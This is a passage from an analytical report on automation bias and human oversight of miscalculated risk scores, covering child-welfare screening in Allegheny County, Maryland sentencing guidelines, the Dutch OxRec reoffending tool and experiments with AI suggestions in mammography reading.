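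Families whose scores were understated probably did differ from the others in other ways. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained two models to predict the size of the error from the other data on each case, and both did substantially better than chance, so the errors were not random. The last column of the table is further evidence of this. When staff investigate a larger share of a group, they usually include more of its milder cases, so the proportion that need help should fall. Here staff investigated a larger share of the families with understated scores and still found a need for help more often.

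This check covers only the families that staff chose to investigate, so it cannot show how many children the staff missed. It is also limited because the investigators, although they did not know the score, belonged to the same agency as the staff.

The investigations themselves may also account for part of the 1.70. If an investigation leads staff to add details about the adults in a family, and the recalculation includes them, the assessed score may rise above the shown one. Some families would then count as underestimated because they had been investigated. The authors think later changes to the records had little effect, which makes this unlikely to explain the whole result. A snapshot of the county's databases at the time of each call would have settled the question, but the county did not store one.

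A baseline from screeners working without the tool would also have helped. Researchers could have applied the fault to the scores of families from before the launch and checked whether screeners then also favoured those whose scores would have been too low. But neither the county nor the researchers managed to reproduce the fault, so nobody can calculate those scores.

### The 41 mistaken flags

The reanalysis also weakened the most quoted comparison in the 2020 study, 66% against 57%. The 57% figure is based on only about 41 families, so chance alone could move it by some 15 points in either direction.

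The limited evidence from those families hints at automation bias. For a family with both an overstated score and a mistaken flag, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times those of a family with the same assessed score and a correct display. The p-value of 0.02 passes the usual 5% threshold but not the paper's stricter one. The investigations that followed were also less likely to find that the family needed help. If a third of comparable investigations led to services or a reopened case, the estimates imply that about 13% of these families' investigations would, though that figure depends on even fewer cases.

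The two papers' findings about mistaken flags can be consistent because they come from different comparisons. The 2020 study compared mistaken flags with correct ones, and staff followed the mistaken ones somewhat less often. The reanalysis compared families who had a mistaken flag with similar families who had none, and the flag seems to have made an investigation more likely. Both findings would be true if screeners weighed the flag against what they had heard and read, or if some screeners judged each case for themselves while others deferred. A third possibility is that some found it easier to investigate than to ask a supervisor for permission not to.

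Overstated scores without a flag may have had a similar effect. They raised the odds of investigation by 19%, and in further tests the increase was concentrated among families with low assessed scores. The researchers acknowledged that this might reflect some automation bias, although investigators found that these families needed help about as often as others.

The two papers also report different overall investigation rates. The 2020 study reports that the county investigated about 45% of cases, while the reanalysis gives 63% before the launch and 57% after it. One difference is that the first study counted children's records and the second counted referrals. If the county investigates a family with one child and screens out a family with four, it has investigated half of the referrals but only a fifth of the records. Counting records therefore gives a lower rate if staff investigate large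 families less often.

That may not be the whole explanation. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) also counted referrals, but found a rate of 43% from December 2016 to July 2018, much closer to the earlier figure. The papers may also have selected cases or classified decisions differently, so rates should be compared only within the same paper.

### Tracking risk and detecting an error

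The patterns in the data could arise without staff noticing anything wrong with the scores, so they don't show that staff caught the tool's mistakes. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), summarising research on the Allegheny tool, however, describes workers as reducing its racial bias by "overriding erroneous decisions".

Eva, the radiologist, showed high error tracking even though she kept her software switched off and never saw its verdicts. Screeners could likewise investigate families with understated scores more often simply because the calls about them were more alarming. They would then be responding to the risk to the children, without having noticed that the scores were wrong.

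Several facts suggest that much of what happened in Allegheny was of this kind. The regression shows that screeners had tracked the assessed score before they had a tool, and they still had the call and the correct records in front of them. Cheng and Chouldechova state that screeners were unaware of the fault. In their regressions, referrals with an understated score were 27 percentage points more likely to be investigated than correctly scored referrals with the same shown score. The gap shrank to 16 points after the researchers adjusted for the month and the supervisor, and to 12 after they also adjusted for characteristics of the referral that anyone handling the call could see, such as the type of allegation and the children's ages. The remaining 12 points may reflect things the researchers could not see, such as the caller's tone or files that the screener had opened.

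Many screeners also paid the score limited attention. In a survey about six months after the launch, only 11% said they always used the tool, and 28% said they almost always did. Another 28% said they did not use it even occasionally. In late 2017 the hotline was short of staff, and screeners began sorting calls into piles by apparent seriousness before generating any scores. Some families they had judged unlikely to be in danger turned out a week or two later to have high scores. If a screener made up her mind before seeing the score, a decision that went against it is not evidence that she resisted it.

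*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports a similar pattern in verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' recorded discussions at work. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they explained the conflict by saying that the algorithm relied too heavily on the past and did not account for context, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score. People who work this way will depart from correct scores as readily as from miscalculated ones, and for the same stated reasons.

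Nearly three quarters of screeners told the county's evaluators that they occasionally came across a score that seemed inaccurate, and a further 11% said that they often did. They told a supervisor, checked the data or contacted technical staff. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* also mentions research in which screeners considered the tool unreliable and made a shared game of working out how it behaved. But screeners may have meant that a score was wrong about the family, not that it had been miscalculated. Their main complaints were that the tool didn't take human judgment into account and relied on outdated information. Over three quarters of the scores were off by at least a point, so if screeners had been able to recognise miscalculations, more than 11% should have said they often saw inaccurate scores.

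The distinction matters for human oversight because staff who track risk without detecting the error protect a family only when the call or the file reveals the danger. They may leave the fault in place, and it will continue to affect every case with little other evidence. Someone who detects the error can report it and have the software repaired. The Allegheny fault persisted until February 2019.

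The results show that not everyone deferred, since the county would then have investigated families with the same shown score equally often. But a good deal of deference is still possible, because the average across a hotline can look like good judgment even when a large minority of decisions involve none. Suppose that 40% of decisions simply followed the screen, and that these led to investigations of 30% of families with shown scores of 11 to 15, whatever their assessed score. If the other 60% of decisions rested on independent judgment and led to investigations of 80% of the families whose scores were understated, the overall rate for those families would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80% = 60%, which is the observed rate.

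De-Arteaga and colleagues calculate that if the tool had made the decisions alone, investigating as many families as the staff did, it would have selected 66% of referrals involving Black children and 51% of other referrals, a gap of fifteen points. The staff investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of nine points, the same as before the tool's launch. Here too, the staff could have produced the smaller gap by considering things that the tool did not, without overriding any scores they recognised as wrong.

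The fault could also make screeners look biased when they were not. Cheng and Chouldechova found that overstated scores were more common for white children than for Black children. Among referrals with the same displayed score, those involving Black children were 3.5 percentage points more likely to be investigated. After the researchers accounted for whether each score was too high, too low or correct, the difference fell to 0.2 points. An auditor who saw only the displayed scores might have attributed the whole gap to prejudice. The assessed scores may still have been unfair, because they too rest on records that may reflect past discrimination.

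### Experience and working conditions

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the hotline's working conditions, but after talking to staff they suggested why the setting might have favoured screeners' own judgment. Screeners could still consult the call and the full records, and had time to examine them. Many had learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to interpret raw records. The tool also gave them only a score.

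If earlier training protected the hotline, screeners who had never worked without the tool should have done worse. To test this, Cheng and Chouldechova identified 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool's launch, and 16 junior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 but started after it. Another 49 people had worked at the hotline on a more temporary basis. All three groups encountered similar scores and similar proportions of errors.

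Junior screeners relied on the score slightly more than senior screeners did. Each additional point in the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior ones. But junior screeners compensated for understated scores just as well. Among referrals without a flag, an understated score was associated with a higher chance of investigation, by 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for junior screeners and 14 for temporary staff. These differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. The groups did not clearly differ on flagged referrals either, though there were only 1,494 of them.

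This weakens the idea that screeners need years of unaided practice but does not rule it out. The junior staff shared an office and supervisors with colleagues who had such practice, and may have learned from those colleagues to read the file first. Screeners could behave differently at a hotline where everyone had been trained on the tool.

Screeners saw the score without its inputs, which could have made errors either easier or harder to catch. If the screen had listed the inputs, a screener who had just read about two earlier reports might have noticed, without redoing the calculation, that the tool counted none. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff might have discovered the fault this way, but they also suspect that a convenient summary would have discouraged people from opening the original records, in which case the zeros would have misled them. More than 60% of screeners in the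 county's survey said that they rarely or never did an additional search when the score was high, in some cases because the score already drew on the same data.

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services was worried that staff agreed with the tool too little. It wrote in 2019 that they were still failing to act on far too many high-risk cases, and that the flags had only slightly increased agreement with the model. Many of the flagged children were older, and screeners did not see the allegations as abuse, but hospital records showed that such children did face a higher risk of serious injury. Some of the overrides in the hotline's data that look like independent judgment may therefore have been mistakes.

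In November 2018 the county replaced the tool with a second version, which dropped the model for repeat reports and added a rule for low scores. If the highest score is below 11 and every child is at least 12 years old, the default is now to screen the call out, and staff have to override it to investigate. The county still uses the tool, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as a support for professional judgment. But the strongest evidence that screeners resisted understated scores comes from a period when they could investigate a low-scoring family without an override, and the one hint that they deferred to the tool came from flags they needed permission to reject. The new rule creates a similar obstacle for screeners who doubt a low score.

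## Miscalculated sentencing recommendations and reoffending scores

Maryland's criminal courts have advisory guidelines that recommend a range of prison time for each offender. In the early 2000s, about one recommendation in ten was wrong because people had misapplied the printed formula, whereas the Allegheny County errors came from software misreading the inputs to a score. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, used Maryland's mistakes to measure how much a recommendation influences a judge. In this section, a wrong recommendation or score is one that differs from what its own formula should have given.

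### Errors in Maryland's worksheets

To work out a recommendation, a lawyer or probation agent looks up the seriousness of the offence in the criminal code, scores the defendant's record, and finds the grid cell where the two meet, which gives the lowest and highest recommended sentence. The grid has 56 cells for drug offences, 48 for property offences and 120 for violent offences. For violent offences, the preparer also adds points for the circumstances of the crime. The judge receives the finished worksheet, chooses a sentence, writes it on the form and signs. Judges may go outside the range without giving a reason, and fewer than half of all sentences fell within it.

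The study covers 17,052 sentences that the state's circuit courts passed between July 2001 and 2004 on men aged 18 to 35, each convicted on a single count. The researchers recalculated every recommended range from the worksheet entries. When the result differed from the recorded range, two interns at the state's sentencing commission found the original form, so that the researchers could discard cases where the worksheet was right but someone mistyped it into the database after sentencing. The commission's executive director then reviewed a random sample of 100 remaining errors. He disagreed about 11 and could not settle another 20, and the researchers used his comments to tighten their criteria.

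The final sample contained 1,714 errors. The preparer had copied the wrong range from the grid in 1,588 cases, taken the wrong seriousness score from the code in 100, and made an arithmetic error in 26. The recommendation was too high in 936 cases and too low in 778. Measured at the midpoint of the range, the correct recommendation averaged 45 months. High errors added an average of 27 months and low errors removed an average of 18, but the median error was about a year in either direction.

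### Were they really accidents?

The method works only if the errors had nothing to do with how severely the judge wanted to punish. Several patterns suggest the errors came from ordinary carelessness. They were rarer for offences that the local court handled often. In drug cases, public defenders and private lawyers, who seldom prepared the final worksheet, made more errors than probation agents. Prosecutors' errors did not tend to make recommendations harsher, which suggests prosecutors were not inflating the numbers.

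The errors were not perfectly random, because among violent and property offences, low errors were more common in graver cases and high errors in milder ones. This is probably partly because someone who misreads the harshest cell of a sentencing grid can only land on a lighter one. The researchers adjusted for the correct recommendation, which should remove most of the problem.

Plea bargaining is a more serious worry. Suppose a prosecutor and a defence lawyer agree on seven years, then write a range around seven years on the worksheet so that the judge will accept the deal. The range would look like an error and the sentence would match it, but only because the judge had accepted the deal. Almost 80% of cases with high errors ended in a plea, compared with about 70% of cases with correct worksheets. After the researchers adjusted for other features of the case, the link between errors and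 pleas remained only for high errors in drug cases.

Bushway and colleagues rely mainly on a falsification test in their reply. They took the 15,338 correct worksheets, randomly labelled 1,752 of them as errors, and split the recommendations on those worksheets into a "correct" part and an "erroneous" part. Both parts came from a genuine recommendation, so judges should have responded to them equally, and within the margin of error they did. In drug cases, for example, each invented excess month was associated with 13.9 more days of sentence and each ordinary month with 11.7. Judges responded only about half as strongly to the real excess months. Bushway and colleagues argue that the response would not have been weaker if the lawyers had meant to recommend the excess.

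The test makes it unlikely that most of the errors were plea bargains, but some could have been. If half of the excess months came from deals that judges honoured in full and half from mistakes they ignored, the average response would also be about half the usual one. Low errors are better evidence because plea bargains did not predict them. In drug cases, judges responded to low errors about as strongly as to high ones.

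### Days of sentence per recommended month

The main regression divides each recommendation into the part that was correct and the part that was not. Leaving out the constant, it is

sentence in days = β₁ × correct months + β₂ × excess months − β₃ × missing months + controls.

If the correct figure is 60 months, a worksheet that shows 72 has 60 correct months and 12 excess months, and one that shows 48 has 60 correct months and 12 missing ones. The controls include the defendant's age and race, the court, the date, the type of lawyer, whether there was a plea, and who prepared the worksheet.

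β₁ alone shows little about how much the worksheet influences judges. Judges give longer sentences for more serious crimes, and the guidelines recommend longer sentences for them too, so sentences would rise with recommendations even if no judge read the worksheets. The other two coefficients isolate the effect of the recommended number, because months added or omitted by mistake have no basis in the case. Both coefficients are zero if judges ignore the worksheet or correct its mistakes, and both equal β₁ if judges respond to a mistaken month exactly as they do to a genuine one.

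| Type of offence | Days per correct month (β₁) | Days added per excess month (β₂) | Days removed per missing month (β₃) | β₂ / β₁ | β₃ / β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 11.8 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Violence | 21.5 | 12.6 | 21.7 | 0.59 | 1.01 |
| Property | 13.0 | 0.5* | 2.1* | 0.04 | 0.16 |

An asterisk marks estimates that did not differ significantly from zero.

Three men with the same record who commit the same violent crime should get the same recommendation, say, 60 months. If the first man's worksheet is correct but the second man's shows 72 months, the second can expect a sentence 12 × 12.6 = 151 days (about five months) longer than the first man's. If 72 months had been the correct recommendation for his crime, the difference would have been 12 × 21.5 = 258 days. If the third man's worksheet shows 48 months, he can expect a sentence 12 × 21.7 = 260 days shorter than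 the first man's. Because someone copied from the wrong cells, the second and third men's expected sentences differ by more than 13 months.

The last two columns of the table measure how much the guidelines themselves influence sentences. The ratio is the share of the relationship between recommendations and sentences that is due to the recommendation itself. A ratio of zero means that sentences follow recommendations only because judges and guidelines agree about the facts. In drug cases the ratio is a little over half, and the rest of the relationship comes from features of the case that judges would have punished anyway.

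The result for property crime is less certain than it looks. Excess months clearly had little effect, but the estimate for missing months is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a full response of 13 days a month.

### What the ratio shows about deference

The ratio compares judges' response to errors with their usual response to correct recommendations, so a ratio of one does not mean that they copied the recommendation. Judges in violent cases added 21.5 days for each correctly recommended month, whereas copying the recommendation would have added about 30.

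The estimate for drug cases is also an average across judges. Each judge may have weighed the worksheet's number and given it moderate influence, or half of them may have responded to mistaken months as fully as to correct ones while the other half disregarded the worksheet. The researchers could not distinguish these possibilities because the database did not include judges' names.

Violent cases with months missing from the recommendation come closest to a pattern of deference, because the facts behind those months seem to have added nothing to the sentence. But in the published version of the study, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) write that judges "appear eager to go along with an erroneous lesser sentence", which suggests a different explanation. Almost half of Maryland's sentences were below the recommended minimum, so many judges evidently found the guidelines too harsh. Such a judge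 could use a range that was too low to protect herself when giving the lenient sentence she already favoured, but would have questioned a range that was too high.

In violent cases that ended in a plea, a missing month shortened the sentence by 13.9 days, compared with 17.7 days per correct month, so judges partly discounted those errors too. The study found no general racial difference in how judges treated mistakes, but one estimate suggests a difference in violent cases, where a missing month shortened the sentence by about 30 days for defendants who were not Black and about 21 days for Black defendants.

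Bushway and colleagues attribute the contrast between types of crime to judges' experience. Circuit judges have often served in lower courts, where property crimes make up much of the work, so they have a sense of what sentence a theft deserves. Drug offences account for about 60% of convictions, while violent offences are rarer and their sentencing recommendations are harder to calculate. This explanation is plausible, but the three types of crime also differ in other ways. For example, releasing the wrong person does more harm when the crime is violent, which may make a judge less willing to rely on her own view.

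A more direct test of experience gave mixed results. If familiarity protects judges from errors, an error should affect sentences less for offences that the local court had often seen that year. Errors that made the recommendation too high showed no such pattern. In violent cases, months missing from the recommendation shortened sentences more where similar cases were common. Experience also made little measurable difference among Allegheny County's screeners.

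Judges could discount errors without noticing them. A judge who finds a drug offence ordinary may pass an ordinary sentence whatever the recommended range, and never discover that the range was wrong. Most of the errors were easy to check, since both scores were on the form and the judge needed only to look up one cell in a table. But a Baltimore public defender told the researchers that he noticed about one incorrect worksheet a year. His copy was the last of six sheets of contact paper, and he often had trouble reading it.

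The errors had less effect on the time people actually spent in prison. Parole boards can see the worksheet, but they also know how a prisoner has behaved since the trial. In drug cases, an excess month added about three days to time served. For violent and property offences, the researchers detected no effect on time served.

### How federal courts treat a miscalculated range

American federal courts have to decide in individual cases whether a wrong recommendation affected the sentence. The federal sentencing guidelines have been advisory since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* (2005), but judges must still calculate the recommended range and start from it.

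In *Molina-Martinez v. United States* (2016), the trial judge used a range of 77 to 96 months when the correct range was 70 to 87, and imposed 77 months. The defence had not objected, so on appeal the defendant had to show a reasonable probability that the correct range would have led to a different sentence. The appeals court required additional evidence because 77 months lies within both ranges. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement, holding that a wrong range will usually be enough to show this by itself, unless the record shows that the judge would have chosen the same sentence anyway. The Court also noted that the sentence was the lowest in the range the judge believed applied, and a judge who had ignored that range would have had no particular reason to choose 77 months.

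*Rosales-Mireles v. United States* (2018) was about whether appeals courts should correct such errors. A probation officer had counted one conviction twice, which produced the same pair of ranges, and the judge imposed 78 months. The appeals court accepted that the mistake had probably affected the sentence but let the sentence stand because the result did not "shock the conscience". The Supreme Court held that appeals courts should ordinarily correct such an error, since resentencing takes little effort and the error may keep someone in prison longer than necessary.

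The Court therefore presumes the influence that the Maryland study measures. Part of its evidence was that since 2007, federal judges had sentenced outside the range without a government request in fewer than a fifth of cases. By the Maryland study's logic, this is weak evidence of that influence, since judges may stay within the range simply because they agree with it. The Maryland estimates support the presumption for drug and violent offences, but much less for property offences.

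The Maryland findings cannot be transferred directly to federal courts. Federal judges must explain a sentence outside the recommended range, and appeals courts review it. Maryland's judges faced neither constraint, so errors in the range probably have more effect in federal courts. A larger effect would not show that federal judges have stopped thinking for themselves, since the law requires them to start from the range.

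### A Dutch reoffending score with swapped formulas

Probation officers in the Netherlands write reports advising prosecutors and judges about suspects, convicted offenders and prisoners. From 2018 they had to include a score from OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, in every report. OxRec uses 13 facts about a person, including age, sex, income, neighbourhood and drug use, to estimate the probability of reoffending within one year and within two years. It also assigns a risk category, which for reoffending of any kind is low below 30%, medium from 30% to 50% and high above 50%.

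In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"). Its inspectors had read the tool's code and version history and found three faults that dated from its introduction. The tool swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people outside prison, so it understated the risk for prisoners and overstated it for everyone else. For general reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571, which understated the risk for drug users. It also treated people who had been in prison for less than six months as if they were not prisoners, so the swap accidentally gave them the right formula.

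The probation service had also dropped two of the original inputs, migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. It removed migration background to avoid discriminating by ethnicity, and gave everyone the same fraction of that factor's weight. The researchers who tested OxRec on Dutch offenders had no data on severe mental illness. The software treated everyone as free of it, which understated the reoffending risk of people who were ill.

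### A fifth or a quarter

Accounts of the affair differ on the error rate. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), says about a quarter of recommendations had an incorrect risk. *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (Dutch News, 2026) puts the figure at 20%.

The inspectors' full report supports the figure of a fifth. For general reoffending, the category was wrong in just over 21% of cases, too low in 14.4% and too high in 6.7%. For violent reoffending, it was wrong in about 6%. When a member of parliament asked about "a quarter", State Secretary van Bruggen (2026) replied with the 21% and 6% figures in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*. The inspectorate may have arrived at "a quarter" by rounding up generously, or by counting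 cases in which either category was wrong.

These figures are shares of possible answer combinations, not of real people. The inspectors generated all of the more than 2.9 million combinations and calculated the risk for each with and without the faults. Very rare combinations counted as much as common ones, so the true share of wrong categories could be higher or lower than 21%. The risk was too low in 75% of the combinations, but the swap made it too high for people outside prison. Whether it was more often too low or too high in practice therefore depends on how many of the service's clients were in custody.

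The 21% also includes the effect of the two dropped inputs. Part of the "error" therefore comes from a deliberate decision not to score people by their migration background, which the software carried out as intended.

Seena Fazel, an Oxford psychiatrist who co-developed OxRec, disputed the scale of the problem. In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), Fazel attributed the faults to the local software, which the original developers had no part in. Fazel's team had simulated 100,000 people and found that predicted risk differed by about 1% on average. Fazel added that no more than 3% of people in comparable samples have a severe mental illness.

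The results of the two simulations may be closer than they seem. The inspectors found that underestimates of general reoffending averaged 4.9 percentage points and overestimates 6.2. Across all combinations, the typical error was about 5 points, but the average is only about 2 if overestimates and underestimates cancel out. For violent reoffending, the typical error was about 1 point. Fazel's figure could reflect a more realistic population, a focus on violence or this kind of cancelling. The newspaper's account doesn't make clear which.

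Fazel also rejected the inspectors' criticism that the tool relied on old Swedish data, because the developers had adapted it for the Netherlands. When they tested the model on 15,401 Dutch offenders, it overstated their risk, so they lowered everyone's score in the same way. But they kept the relative weights of the factors, which came from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. Even a correctly calculated OxRec score could therefore be wrong about a person's risk.

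### The probation service's response

The inspectorate told the heads of the three probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. They corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but did not suspend OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public. Van Bruggen explained that staff first needed new working arrangements. During the suspension, officers assess the risk of reoffending without the score and have a colleague check their work. The probation service intends to bring OxRec back after repairing it.

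Jessica Westerik, a director of the probation service, called the findings "very confrontational". Dutch News reported that she could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of the faults, but thought it very unlikely. The service argues in its defence that the score never determined any decision. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), a record of parliamentary questions and answers, the government repeats the service's description of the score as a "mirror" for the officer's own judgment. It also said it knew of no case in which the tool had demonstrably led to an unjustly harsh sentence.

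That is weak reassurance, because nobody, including the inspectors, had examined how the faults affected actual advice. The justice ministry argued in its response to the findings, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), that nobody could establish this afterwards, because an officer's judgment cannot be reconstructed.

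### How often officers departed from the score

The inspectors found that officers' final judgment matched OxRec's result in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024. Staff used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in that period, so officers departed from its result in roughly 9,600 cases a year. The agreement rate was 82% for three other tools, which officers use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences.

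A rate of 78% is compatible with almost any amount of deference. If OxRec's category was wrong in 21% of cases, officers who never looked at it and always reached the category that the correct formula would have given would have agreed with it in 79%. Agreement would also be about 78% if officers copied OxRec's category in 70% of cases and judged the other 30% independently, agreeing with it in about a quarter of those. The inspectors did not have separate agreement rates for right and wrong categories, so nobody can tell from their figure which possibility is closer to the truth.

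Officers' working practice gives more reason for concern. A training podcast told them that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that an officer who thought a risk was medium when OxRec returned "low" could check how close the percentage was to the boundary and adjust her judgment accordingly. Officers had to explain any departure from the score. The software displayed the result and then immediately asked for the officer's final judgment, although the score would be a more useful check on her judgment if she saw it after committing to an answer.

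The inspectors interviewed five officers. Some said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, that it meant they had to think and explain less, and that it could decide doubtful cases. Others stressed that they still had to give full reasons and could disagree with it. An earlier university analysis found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal record were the strongest influences on officers' judgments, and that for violence the score was the strongest. This relationship is hard to interpret for the same reason as β₁ in Maryland. Officers consider many of the same facts that the tool uses, so their conclusions would be related to the score even if they never saw it.

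### Seven years without detection

Officers used the faulty score for about seven years, probably around 300,000 times if the recent rate was typical, before inspectors found the faults in the code. The officers may still have been judging for themselves. The Allegheny fault also went unnoticed for years, even though screeners investigated many of the families whose scores it had lowered.

Dutch officers had little chance of recognising a miscalculation. They could not see the weights behind a score, a result of 34% looks as plausible as one of 39%, and they often never learned whether a client had reoffended. An officer who disagreed with a score could reasonably assume that the tool had missed something, such as a violent partner or friends involved in crime, and record her own view. She would have been exercising judgment without suspecting a fault that affected every case. An officer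 who deferred would not have noticed the fault either, so the long absence of complaints does not show whether officers were deferring or exercising judgment.

The episode does show that human review of each score did not protect the organisation from a software fault. Individual officers could not see the pattern, but their overrides might have revealed it. If officers were tracking the true risk, they should have raised the category of prisoners, and lowered that of people outside prison, more often than they would have with correct scores. A yearly count of overrides by custody status could have exposed the swap. No difference between the groups would have been some evidence of deference.

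As the ministry says, nobody can reconstruct what an officer would have written about a particular suspect, but it may still be possible to estimate the effect on groups. The faults are known exactly, so anyone with the stored answers could calculate the assessed score for each real case. Officers also worked under three conditions within about a year. They had scores from the swapped formulas until autumn 2025, scores from the correct formulas until February 2026, and no scores after that.

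Some prisoners' answers produced "low" before the repair and "medium" after it. If officers' judgments of such prisoners rose when the formula changed, the score was influencing the officers. If officers had already rated these prisoners as medium and continued to do so after the suspension, the score had made little difference. The comparison would be imperfect, because some officers may have heard about the faults and the mix of cases may have changed. Randomizing who sees a score, as researchers have done with bail recommendations, would give a clearer answer.

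## Wrong suggestions in mammography reading

Researchers test deference in breast screening by asking radiologists to read old mammograms, some of which come with wrong suggestions. A suggestion counts as wrong here if it conflicts with a biopsy result, years of follow-up or the agreed reading of experienced radiologists.

### The reading task and the BI-RADS categories

A screening mammogram usually consists of two X-ray images of each breast. The reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the early signs are subtle. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* explains that readers miss cancers either by never finding the abnormality or by finding it and dismissing it as harmless. Wrong advice could make either mistake more likely.

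Radiologists in many countries also grade what they see on a standard scale, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, or BI-RADS.

| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assessment incomplete | More imaging |
| 1 | Nothing to report | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Another scan after a short interval |
| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy |
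| 5 | Very likely cancer | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Treatment |

Experiments usually leave out categories 0 and 6, since participants can't order more images or a biopsy. Some grading errors matter more than others. If a reader chooses 3 instead of 4, the woman waits months for another scan when she should have had a biopsy, but if the reader chooses 4 instead of 5, she has the biopsy anyway. A low grading score therefore doesn't mean that readers missed the same share of cancers.

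### Early experiments with computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection, a forerunner of today's AI tools, marks areas of a mammogram that might be cancer, and the reader interprets them. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how often readers miss a cancer that such a tool has missed. They selected 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The tool had failed on at least half of the cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking the wrong place. Twenty British readers who saw the tool's output recalled only 52% of the women with cancer.

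The researchers could not tell whether the tool had misled these readers or the cancers were simply hard to see. They therefore recruited 19 other readers, who saw the same cases without the tool and recalled 68% of the cancers. The difference between the groups was largest for cancers that the tool had not marked correctly. Because the researchers had not originally planned the second group, they could not assign readers to the groups at random, though the two groups had similar experience and qualifications.

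Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues suggest in *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* (2005) that readers took the absence of marks on an ambiguous image as support for "no cancer". They call this arguably rational, because nearly all unmarked cases are normal. The readers had also used the tool in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers, and the researchers had tried to hide that it would now miss far more. Some readers may therefore have given the marks the weight they deserved in the earlier trial.

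### Twelve wrong categories in forty

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 gave the wrong BI-RADS category.

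The last column of the table gives the lowest possible value of error tracking, calculated from the other two columns. When a suggestion is right, a reader who grades correctly has followed it. When it is wrong, a reader who grades incorrectly may have followed it or chosen another wrong category, so the share of incorrect grades is an upper limit on the rate of following wrong suggestions. The last column subtracts this upper limit from the rate of following right suggestions.

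| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Lowest possible error tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | About 0 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 6 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28 points |

Inexperienced readers may have followed wrong suggestions as often as right ones. They did not copy every suggestion, since they departed from about a fifth of the right ones. A reader who copied every suggestion would have graded 70% of the 40 mammograms correctly. The rates in the table imply that inexperienced readers graded about 62% correctly, moderately experienced readers about 64%, and very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, about 71%.

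Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. On the study's measure of bias towards such suggestions, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced readers. In a clinic, following these suggestions would be a commission error, leading to extra scans and needless biopsies.

Nobody graded the mammograms without suggestions, so it is unknown how much of the fall in accuracy the wrong suggestions caused. If inexperienced readers would have graded half of the 12 mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points. If they would have graded only a quarter correctly, the drop was about five points. The 12 may have been harder than the 28 mammograms that came with right suggestions, but difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The inexperienced readers'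 score of 19.8% is about what a person would get by choosing among five categories at random, and trained radiologists working without suggestions should do better than that.

The missing baseline makes the effect of experience even harder to interpret. All three groups scored about 80% with correct suggestions, which hides any difference in how well they grade unaided. The very experienced readers' 26-point lead under wrong suggestions could come from resisting advice more, grading better, or both. Better graders should also follow wrong suggestions less often, because their own evidence is stronger.

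The simulated tool limits the conclusions in other ways. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, in readings that had no consequences and with far more errors than a tool in clinical use would make. A simulated tool also has no real accuracy, so there is no Bayesian benchmark for how far a sensible reader should have trusted it. Readers had only a run of ten correct answers to go on, which is a fair reason for trust. Real software also fails on particular kinds of image. Its errors will be harder to catch than those placed by researchers if it tends to fail on images that readers also find difficult, and easier to catch if it fails on images that readers find easy.

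*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, lists safeguards that Dratsch proposed, including teaching users how the system reaches its conclusions. Some of the same researchers had a chance to test something similar.

### Explanations and attitudes

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, recruited 92 radiologists, about a third from Europe and two thirds from Iran, to grade 15 mammograms online. Each breast had its own AI suggestion, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong. Six were off by one category and the other two were off by two. Four were too high and four too low.

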